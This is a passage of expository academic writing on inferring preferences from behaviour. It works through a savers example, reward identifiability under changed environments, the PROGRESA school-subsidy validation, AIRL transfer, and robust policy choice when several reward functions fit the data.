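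*Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same volunteer project but assumes that players optimise perfectly and have unusual preferences. Dupuy studies how much risk servers take. A risky serve misses more often but also wins more points outright. Most players serve more cautiously than they would if they only wanted to win, and Dupuy's explanation is that they enjoy winning rallies. The estimated weight on rallies is positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. Without this preference, a player's expected prize money at the US Open would be about $33,000 higher.

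Once a serve lands in, Dupuy's players care about

$$f+\beta k$$

where *f* is the chance of winning with the serve alone, *k* is the chance of winning through a rally, and $\beta$ is above 1 for someone who enjoys rallies. But a player who only wants to win, and who overestimates their chance of winning through a rally by a factor of $\beta$, would maximize exactly the same expression. Serving choices alone therefore can't reveal whether a player values those wins 10% more or expects them 10% more often.

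Dupuy supports the first interpretation with evidence from outside the matches. Players often talk about wanting to enjoy their tennis. Top players also spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. The training time is only weak evidence of enjoyment, as players may practise rallies mainly because rallies need more practice. The two studies examine different decisions, so both could be right.

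### Households that learn from experience

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) simulates households that have the same preferences and differ only in what has happened to them. Each starts with the correct estimate of what its money is worth to it in future, then revises this estimate by a form of Q-learning as its income changes.

The simulation reproduces two findings about real households. First, unemployed households that used to have little money in the bank spend more of a government transfer than those that used to have plenty. The two groups spend 50 and 34 cents of each dollar in the simulation, compared with 53 and 29 cents in the data. Second, households with more past unemployment consume less than others with the same current income and assets.

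More familiar explanations do not easily explain both findings. Impatient households would spend more of a transfer, but they would also consume more in general. Households that had grown more worried about losing their jobs would consume less, but would also spend less of a transfer. Errors in learning can both lower a household's spending and increase the share of a transfer it spends.

An analyst who assumes that households have already solved their planning problem would mistake such learning for a difference in preferences. Suppose a spell of unemployment leads one of the original savers to estimate the benefit of high savings at 3 points when it is really 2. They now save in 85% of months, and the analyst infers $w_{safe}=3$. In Kaplowitz's long simulations, households seem to drift back towards the correct estimates. The inferred weight would drift back too, although the saver's preferences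 never changed.

The simulation shows that learning could produce these patterns but doesn't establish that it does. It also accounts for only about two thirds of the gap in spending between the two groups of unemployed households.

### People who switch intentions

Researchers disagree about whether contributions to the shared pot reveal preferences at all in the public goods games that Hausladen and colleagues studied. Suppose that for each pound a player contributes, all four members of the group receive 40p. Contributing a pound costs the player 60p and gives the other three a total of £1.20. If the player understands this, contributing suggests that they value the others' money at least half as much as their own. But if they think that contributing makes them richer, their contribution doesn't show how much they care about others. Researchers have variously attributed contributions to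 preferences, confusion and mixtures of the two.

Studies that sort players into types have typically left 16% to 32% of players in a residual group, with labels such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues instead use a model in which players can switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention. They applied it to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players and classed 21.4% of the players as Switchers.

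If this is right, a single set of weights describes about a fifth of the players poorly. For example, someone might contribute in 90% of rounds when feeling cooperative and 10% when feeling selfish, and spend half the time in each mood. A single set of weights would represent this person as indifferent between contributing and keeping the money, although they never are. If each mood has an 80% chance of continuing into the next round, the person repeats their last action 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with one set of weights.

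A researcher can model players who switch between intentions and still keep the reward function fixed during training. To do this, the researcher includes the current intention in the state, gives each intention its own set of weights, and fixes the probabilities of moving between intentions. The agent's behaviour then changes with its intention. For players who stick to one strategy, a single set of weights may be enough.

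However, switching is flexible enough as an explanation that it can hide other errors in the model. If the person in the example drew a new mood every round, their choices would look exactly like those of someone who was indifferent and tossed a coin. The more often people switch, the harder it is to distinguish switching from noise. A player who copies what the others did last round could also seem to switch intentions, unless the model takes the others' contributions into account.

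An agent meant to help such a person also has to decide which intention to serve. Averaging the two sets of weights would produce a compromise the person may not want in either mood, and the agent can't learn from their choices which mood should count for more.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Choices reflect other influences besides preferences, and researchers can try to measure some of these separately. For example, they can track attention by recording people's eye movements or the information they click on. Suppose the household values its time at 10p a minute but notices the delivery fee on only half of the evenings when it needs food. It orders on 97% of the evenings when it overlooks the fee and 38% of the others, or 67% overall. An analyst who assumes full attention would infer a value of about 13.5p a minute, but could correct this estimate by knowing when the household looked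 at the fee.

But people may look at a price without giving it weight, and a regular customer may know the fee without looking. Rawat and Rust describe another approach, in which the researcher infers both the reward and the effort that attention takes from people's choices. This can help test a model of limited attention, but it isn't an independent check because it relies on the choices again.

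Belief surveys address the savers' problem more directly. If households say that saving works half the time, the analyst can divide the inferred weight of 2 by 0.5 and get the correct value of 4. But an error in the answer changes the result, so an answer of 40% would give 5 and an answer of 60% would give 3.3. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" may mean that they have no idea, and the chance people report may differ from the one they act on.

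The preference questionnaires described earlier state the outcomes, so the answers don't depend on people's beliefs about saving. A researcher could ask people to choose between a month of spending and a month of high savings, with everything else equal. If the answers have a noise scale of 1, people with $w_{safe}=4$ should choose the savings 95% of the time, compared with 73% for people with $w_{safe}=2$.

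People face no consequences for their answers to hypothetical questions, so they may give answers that make them look prudent. Their answers can also depend on irrelevant details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people report their own values, and that the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Belief surveys and preference questions are more convincing together because they are prone to different errors. If the households said that saving works about half the time, and their hypothetical choices separately implied a $w_{safe}$ of about 4, the analyst would have good reason to distrust the estimate of 2, even if it reproduced their behaviour well.

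## Testing the weights in a changed environment

Besides using surveys, researchers can check inferred weights by seeing whether an agent with the same weights still behaves as people do after circumstances change. The change may be to prices, the rules about what people can do, or the transition probabilities, and researchers can make it themselves or wait for it to happen.

Suppose the savers, who have been saving in 69% of months, learn that saving will now work only half the time. When it fails, their savings will be low the next month, as if they had spent. Unlike the mistaken households in the previous section, they are right about this. Saving now buys half as much future security, so the log-odds of saving are

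$$0.9\times0.5\,w_{safe}-w_{spend}$$

The four pairs of weights that fitted the old record equally well now make different predictions:

| $w_{spend}$ | $w_{safe}$ | Months with saving if saving always works | Months with saving if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 47.5% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 69% | 60% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| −1.7 | −1 | 69% | 78% |

Saving now provides less security, so people who value security save less often, while those who only dislike spending have no reason to change. After 100 months under the new conditions, the standard error of the saving rate is about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 47.5% from one of 69%. More months under the old conditions would not have helped tell the two motives apart.

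### Decision rules and the preferences behind them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy. People's decision rules are responses to current policies, so the rules change when the policies do. A forecaster needs to know something that stays the same, such as people's preferences. "Save in 69% of months" is a decision rule that stops being accurate when saving becomes unreliable, while the weights (1, 2) are supposed to remain accurate.

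Inferring a reward doesn't guarantee this. An agent trained on the log-policy reward, $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$, repeats the old policy in every environment. To see why, let $\sigma=1$ and try $V(s)=0$ in all states. Then $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$ whatever the transition probabilities are, and

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a|s)}=\log 1=0$$

so the trial values solve the soft Bellman equation. For the savers, this reward is the same as the weights (−0.8, 0) apart from a constant, which is why that row of the table stays at 69%. If a reward of this kind passes a test in a changed environment, a copied policy would have passed it too.

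Researchers can also predict the effects of some new policies without knowing anyone's preferences. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a wage subsidy in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (2006). If the subsidy matters to people only through their pay, someone who earns £10 an hour and gets a 20% subsidy should work as many hours as a similar person who already earns £12. A researcher with data on people at both wages can predict the subsidy's effect by comparing the hours these two groups work. The method fails if people respond to the subsidy itself as well as the money, or if nobody in the data earns £12.

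Predicting held-out later periods is a weaker test of a model than predicting behaviour under a new policy. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, discuss a 1997 study by Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin that estimated a model of young men's careers and forecast their jobs at later ages. The forward-looking model predicted white-collar employment better than a purely statistical one, but blue-collar employment worse. Careers follow strong trends with age, which were already built into the model, so quite different models could have made similar forecasts.

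A large change in a pension plan was more revealing. One company's plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65, and in 1982 the company offered a bonus to those over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise estimated several models on data from before the offer. A model that assumed workers look ahead was better than a standard statistical model at predicting who would leave. Copying workers' past behaviour could not have shown the effect of the bonus, because nobody had been offered one before.

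### Recovering the weights from two environments

A researcher can also use the changed environment to estimate the weights. If people save in 69% of months when saving always works and in 47.5% when it works half the time, there are two equations:

$$0.9\,w_{safe}-w_{spend}=0.8,\qquad 0.45\,w_{safe}-w_{spend}=-0.1$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.45\,w_{safe}=0.9$, so $w_{safe}=2$ and $w_{spend}=1$. This still assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1.

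The change has to be large to be useful. With 100 months in each environment, the standard error of $w_{safe}$ is about 0.65. If saving had become only slightly less reliable, working 90% of the time, the equations would be nearly the same and the standard error would be about 3.3.

Both equations also rely on the assumption that people care about only two features. Rawat and Rust cite a theorem by Cao and colleagues that does without such a list. It states that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the whole reward function up to a constant. For the savers, the argument is short:

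1. Suppose another reward leads to the same behaviour as the true one in both environments. It must then equal the true reward plus potential shaping in each, with some function $h_1$ in the old environment and $h_2$ in the new one.
2. Spending has the same consequences in both environments, so the shaping terms for spending must agree: $0.9h_1(\text{low})-h_1(s)=0.9h_2(\text{low})-h_2(s)$ for both states *s*. This is possible only if $h_1=h_2$.
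3. Saving leads to high savings for certain in one environment and half the time in the other. The shaping terms for saving agree only if $h(\text{high})$ equals the average of $h(\text{high})$ and $h(\text{low})$.
4. So *h* is the same in both states, and the two rewards differ by a constant.

Even very different environments can leave some preferences unknown. Suppose people also enjoy summer more than winter. They can't affect the season, so we can't infer this preference from their choices, whether or not saving is reliable. But we don't need to know it to predict how much they save in a third environment, unless they gain some control over the season, for example by being able to move south.

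Rawat and Rust cite a theorem by Rolland and colleagues on when inferred rewards transfer to new environments. If the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the inferred reward transfers even when the data don't fully determine it.

Transfer can fail badly if the reward also depends on what happens next. While saving always worked, nobody saved and then found their savings low, so the old record doesn't show how much people mind this. Suppose they lose an extra 4 points whenever it happens. Their log-odds of saving in the new environment are then $-0.1-4/2=-2.1$, and they save in only 11% of months. If they don't mind at all, they save in 47.5%. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards may depend on the next state, data from one environment can leave the best policy in another completely undetermined wherever the transition probabilities differ.

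### Changes that don't distinguish the rewards

Some changes to the environment don't make equivalent rewards produce different behaviour. If people receive a bonus worth 0.5 points for every month in which they save, and saving always works, their log-odds of saving rise from 0.8 to 1.3, so they save in 79% of months under all four pairs of weights. Potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities, which the bonus doesn't change, so rewards that were equivalent without the bonus are still equivalent with it.

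Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust also summarize, show that researchers can correctly make some kinds of predictions about new conditions without knowing which of the equivalent rewards is true. Other kinds depend heavily on the assumption used to select the reward.

This test is limited because a researcher who correctly predicts the response to the bonus has no evidence that (1, 2) is better than (−0.8, 0). The test is harder if the bonus is in money. To predict the effect of a £50 bonus, the researcher has to know how many points £50 is worth, so a correct prediction supports the estimated weight on money.

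### A school subsidy in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin tested a much richer model in this way. In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in grade three to 255 pesos for girls and 225 for boys in grade nine. Total payments averaged about a quarter of family income. To measure the programme's effects, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages where families would begin receiving money in 1998. Families in the other 186 had to wait.

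Todd and Wolpin estimated their model on landless households that had not received any payments, using 1997 and 1998 data from 1,362 households in control villages and 1997 data from 1,949 in treatment villages. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school or stays at home. From age 12, a child can also work for pay. Parents care about consumption, the number of children they have, and their children's schooling and help at home. They plan ahead until the mother is 59. The model has three types of household, with different preferences and incomes.

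School was already free, so nobody in the data had faced a different price for attending. But children who went to school gave up the wages they could have earned. Todd and Wolpin explain how this helps with a simplified family that has one child and thinks only about the current year. Let *w* be the child's possible wage, $\alpha$ the average value to parents of sending the child to school, measured in pesos, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a normally distributed shock to that value. The chances of attending without a subsidy and with a subsidy of *b* are

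$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-w}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha-w+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of 2,000 pesos for a child who could earn 6,000 has the same effect as lowering the wage to 4,000. Families whose children face different wages therefore reveal how families would respond to a subsidy.

Wages have to differ for reasons unrelated to how much parents value school. Todd and Wolpin rely partly on distance to the nearest city, which they assume affects children's wages but not parents' preferences. This assumption is questionable because parents near a city may value schooling more if it leads to better jobs there. High wages and high attendance would then occur together because of parents' preferences, and the model would underestimate the effect of a subsidy. The experiment can help reveal such an error.

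The table compares the predictions with what happened in the treatment villages in 1998. Both the predicted and measured effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated each prediction for three sets of families and each measured effect in three ways: by comparing treatment with control villages, by comparing treatment villages before and after, and by combining the two.

| Children | Actual attendance with the subsidy | Predicted attendance with the subsidy | Measured effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
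|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind, finished grade six | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
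| Boys aged 13–15, behind, finished grade six | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

Nearly all younger children were already in school, and the predictions for them were within two percentage points. For ages 12 to 15, predicted attendance was within one point of the actual rates. A forecast that attendance would stay at its 1997 level would have been 11.5 points too low for girls and 6.8 too low for boys. The model also predicted reasonably well what children did if they were not in school. It predicted that 22.3% of girls would be at home and 2.8% in paid work, and the actual figures were 21.2% and 4.1%.

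However, the predicted effects for boys are too large, and the close match in attendance hides part of this error. Todd and Wolpin calculate each predicted effect by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from the model's prediction with it. But the model's predictions without the subsidy are too low. For boys in the control villages in 1998, it predicts 68.8% attendance when the actual figure was 72.5%, even though those boys were in the data used to fit it. Subtracting the model's own prediction instead gives effects of 10.7 to 12.1 percentage points for boys and 10.9 to 11.7 for girls. These are close to the top of the measured range for girls and well above the range for boys. The model's predicted attendance for boys with the subsidy is nearly right because the low starting rate offsets most of the overestimated effect.

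Chance could account for some of the error. The comparison between villages includes only 262 boys with the subsidy and 182 without it. Even if each boy were an independent observation, the standard error of the measured effect would be about 4 points, so the data don't clearly rule out an effect of 11 points. Todd and Wolpin also note that the measured effects for boys are larger, and similar to those for girls, when the sample includes families with land.

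The model did worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. Its predicted attendance was 7.2 points too high for girls and 8.4 points too high for boys. Many children leave school for good at this stage, and the model may underestimate how hard it is to bring them back. But these groups had only 66 girls and 96 boys, so the errors could again be due to chance.

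Wolpin and Todd (2006) conclude in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, the published version of the study, that the predicted effects track the experimental ones, which is a fair summary for girls. This success mainly supports the estimated trade-off between money and school attendance. Much like the savers' bonus, PROGRESA paid families for an action without changing the consequences of schooling, so it was not a strong test of whether parents value attendance for itself or for what it leads to.

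The held-out treatment data were especially valuable because Todd and Wolpin had chosen the exact form of the parents' reward partly by how well it fitted the other data, so a good fit to those data was weak evidence for the model. They could not adjust the model in the same way to fit families' responses to the programme, because they had set those results aside.

### Using the experiment to estimate the model

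Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, instead estimated a model of school attendance on data from both treatment and control villages, so families' responses to the grants helped determine the weights.

This allowed them to drop an assumption that Todd and Wolpin needed. Without data on grants, a researcher has to assume that a peso of grant money affects attendance as much as a peso of lost wages. But extra money may be worth more or less to a family when its child is in school, perhaps because there are uniforms to buy. Attanasio and colleagues estimated separate effects for grants and wages, which is possible only if some families have received grants. They also prefer to use differences created by the experiment, because wages may vary between villages for reasons related to schooling.

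An experiment used in estimation is no longer an independent test of the model. The model of Attanasio and colleagues reproduces the effect of PROGRESA well, but it was estimated from data that included that effect. Similarly, a researcher who used both of the savers' environments to estimate the two weights would need a third to test them. If saving works a quarter of the time in that third environment, for instance, the weights (1, 2) predict that people will save in 37% of months.

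If an experiment is large enough, researchers can randomly assign different payments to different villages, estimate the weights using some of the payments, and test them on the rest. This was harder with PROGRESA because it had a single schedule of payments.

Despite their different methods, both studies recommend moving money from the lower grades to the higher ones, which in their simulations would keep more children in school for the same total cost. Todd and Wolpin simulate paying only for attendance from grade six onward and raising those payments by 43%. Girls would then complete an average of 0.14 more years of school, and boys 0.11 more, than under the original programme, which added about half a year. The agreement makes the recommendation more credible, though both models could share an error.

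### A disabled robot and a serial fiction platform

A well-known test of transfer in machine learning uses a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Justin Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL, trained learning algorithms on an intact ant and then disabled two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, an ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while an agent using the reward from AIRL learned to crawl with its remaining legs.

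GAIL rewards an agent for visiting the same situations as the demonstrator and acting the same way in them. How often the demonstrator visits each situation depends on how its body works, so the reward contains information about the demonstrator's intact legs as well as its goal. AIRL is meant to separate the two by learning a reward, *g*, and a shaping term, $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, so only *g* is given to the new agent. Keeping both parts would reward the new agent for the old gait, because their sum is close to the log-policy reward.

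Fu and colleagues guarantee that *g* is the true reward, up to a constant, only under the conditions described earlier, including deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. A goal such as reaching a place fits these conditions fairly well, but most human choices don't, because people usually care about the effort or expense of an action as well as where it leads.

In the savers example, AIRL with a state-only reward would infer the weights (0, 0.89) from the old record if it worked perfectly. When saving becomes unreliable, an agent with these weights saves in 60% of months, while people with weights (1, 2) save in 47.5%. The agent has learned something useful about security, since a copied policy saves in 69% of months, but it still saves more often than people do.

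Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, adapted AIRL to rewards that depend on actions. They studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a serialized fiction platform, where readers can pay for the next episode, wait until it is free or give up. They treated giving up as the reference action and assumed that a reader who gives up earns nothing from then on. This sets *h* to zero once the reader has left, which lets them separate the rewards for reading from the shaping term. The state includes the chapter text, processed by neural networks, and the model allows readers to have different preferences.

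Two groups, one that mostly pays to continue and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and nearly all of the purchases. Lee and colleagues then change the platform's rules in simulations. They find that free episodes can lead some readers to buy more later by carrying them through weaker parts of the story. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free also raises revenue.

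These predictions assume that giving up is worth the same to everyone at every point. But a reader who quits just before the ending may keep wondering about it, unlike one who quits early and has nothing to miss. A real change in the rules would be a good test. Lee has also studied such a change with Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir, in which a US fiction platform shortened the waiting times for 10,000 series with over a million users. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce payments because readers waited instead. A researcher could estimate a model on data from before such a change and check whether it predicts both results. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) takes a similar approach, testing its model's predictions on data from after the course platform Coursera began releasing all of a course's material at once.

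### Choosing an action when several rewards fit

Sometimes an agent has to act in a new environment before anyone has data from it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of the rewards that fit and then treat it as the true one. They propose considering all the rewards that fit and choosing the policy whose loss is smallest in the worst case. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit, and $p'$ the new transition probabilities, the chosen policy is

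$$\arg\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\left[\max_{\pi'}V^{r,p'}_{\pi'}-V^{r,p'}_{\pi}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the best achievable value under *r* and the value of the policy chosen.

Suppose an assistant has to manage the savers' money when saving works half the time. The old record fits every pair of weights on the line from (−0.8, 0) to (1, 2), and the assistant rules out anything beyond those two ends. Starting from low savings, the discounted losses are:

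| Policy | Loss if the weights are (1, 2) | Loss if the weights are (−0.8, 0) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend every month | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Save every month | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Save with probability 8/9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An assistant that picked (1, 2) would spend every month and risk losing 8 points. The robust policy saves in eight months out of nine and can lose at most 0.89 points. The assistant can do well without knowing whether people enjoy spending, because it loses little by saving too much if they do.

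Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given purpose. Knowing this loss is more useful than knowing only that the data don't determine the reward, because the possible loss can still be small, as it is in this example. If the worst-case loss is too large, the researcher should collect more data before letting the agent act.

The robust policy depends on which rewards the researcher rules out. If $w_{spend}$ could be as high as 3, with $w_{safe}$ at 4.2 to fit the record, saving every month could lose 11 points. The robust policy would then save in only 42% of months and could lose 4.6 points. A Bayesian researcher would instead weight each reward by its probability, so an extreme but very improbable reward would have little influence. The Bayesian approach seems preferable when the researcher has a good basis for the probabilities.

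A robust policy also doesn't predict what people will do, because people don't hedge against the researcher's uncertainty about their preferences. They save in 47.5% of months at one end of the line and 69% at the other. The saving-rate prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 58%, which could be wrong by about 11 points.

### After a successful prediction

A model that correctly predicts the effect of one change may be little help in predicting another. After the test, Todd and Wolpin used their model to simulate a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade nine, with no other payments. In the simulation, the bonus raises the share of children who finish that grade by about ten percentage points but slightly lowers the share who finish grade six, apparently because parents invest more in some children and less in others. This prediction depends on how families weigh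 a payment that may be years away. The 1998 experiment measured their response to payments that began at once, so it is much weaker evidence for the bonus forecast.

Even with the right weights, a model of individual choices can also predict the wrong behaviour if it leaves out side effects of the change, such as higher wages. If many children leave paid work for school, employers may offer higher wages to attract the rest. Attanasio and colleagues find that PROGRESA did raise children's wages. In Todd and Wolpin's simulation, a 25% rise in those wages would reduce the programme's long-run effect on schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys.

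People's beliefs may not change when their environment does. If nobody tells the savers that saving has become unreliable, they will go on saving in 69% of months until they notice. A researcher who assumes they know would conclude that they don't care about security. PROGRESA was less vulnerable to this problem because families could see the payments. When a change is harder to see, such as a change in the risk of losing a job, researchers need to measure people's beliefs separately.

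Even a correct prediction can conceal a mistaken belief. Suppose the mistaken households from the previous section, whose weights are (1, 4), always think saving is half as likely to work as it really is. When it works half the time, they put the chance at one quarter, so their log-odds are

$$0.9\times0.25\times4-1=-0.1$$

In both environments the households behave like people with weights (1, 2) and accurate beliefs, so the researcher would recover the wrong weights. These weights would also pass a test in a third environment as long as the households' beliefs stayed wrong in the same proportion. The weights would fail if someone corrected those beliefs, because the households would then save more often.

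People with weights (1, 4), accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.45 would also behave this way. They might be content to care so little about next month, or they might regret it every time their savings run out. Changing how often saving works can't reveal which, because they would make the same choices in both cases. If they would rather be more patient, an assistant that used the weights (1, 2) would undervalue their security, even though it had correctly predicted their response to the change.

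In the PROGRESA model, the weights represent the preferences of parents, who make all the decisions about school and work until a child turns 16. A correct forecast of attendance does not show how the children themselves would weigh school against earning money, or whether the parents would make the same trade-off if they were less poor.
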